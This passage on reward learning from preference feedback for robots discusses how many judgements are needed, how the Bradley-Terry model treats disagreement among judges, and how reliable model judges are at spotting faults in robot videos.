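The number of judgements needed depends mostly on how much the designer has already specified. DemPref needed 15 comparisons to set three weights, while Mattson and colleagues used 5,000 to train a network on images. At 20 seconds per comparison, 5,000 would take about 28 hours. Rating 600 attempts at 10 seconds each would take less than two hours, and Mattson and colleagues found that it worked almost as well. Rankings can also reduce how many attempts people need to watch. In simulation, Palan and colleagues found that ranking three attempts was as informative as picking the best of five.

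Judges also disagree, and the Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as a small difference in quality. If 60% of judges want the robot's finger down and 40% want it raised, the best fit puts the rewards for the two attempts 0.41 apart. A learner that maximizes this reward always keeps its finger down, which leaves 40% of the judges dissatisfied. Palan and colleagues avoid this by learning a separate reward for each user, but then each user has to supply comparisons. Model judges can disagree even more. On Guan and colleagues' videos, GPT-4V found 69% of the known faults and Gemini Pro found only 18%, although Gemini was limited to fewer frames and wrongly flagged far fewer good videos.

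More labels won't help if judges attend only to success. The synthetic labels in the debris experiment and most of RoboMeter's comparisons depend on the result, so they add little about how the robot did the task. A designer can learn more by showing judges pairs of successful attempts and asking how well the robot carried out the task in each. Since both attempts succeed, any consistent preference must come from how the robot did the task.

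Feedback removes a quirk only if judges object to it. If they don't care whether the robot raises its finger, a tracking reward used alongside the feedback still favors the raised finger. The designer has to infer from the judges' indifference that the finger should be left out of the tracking error.
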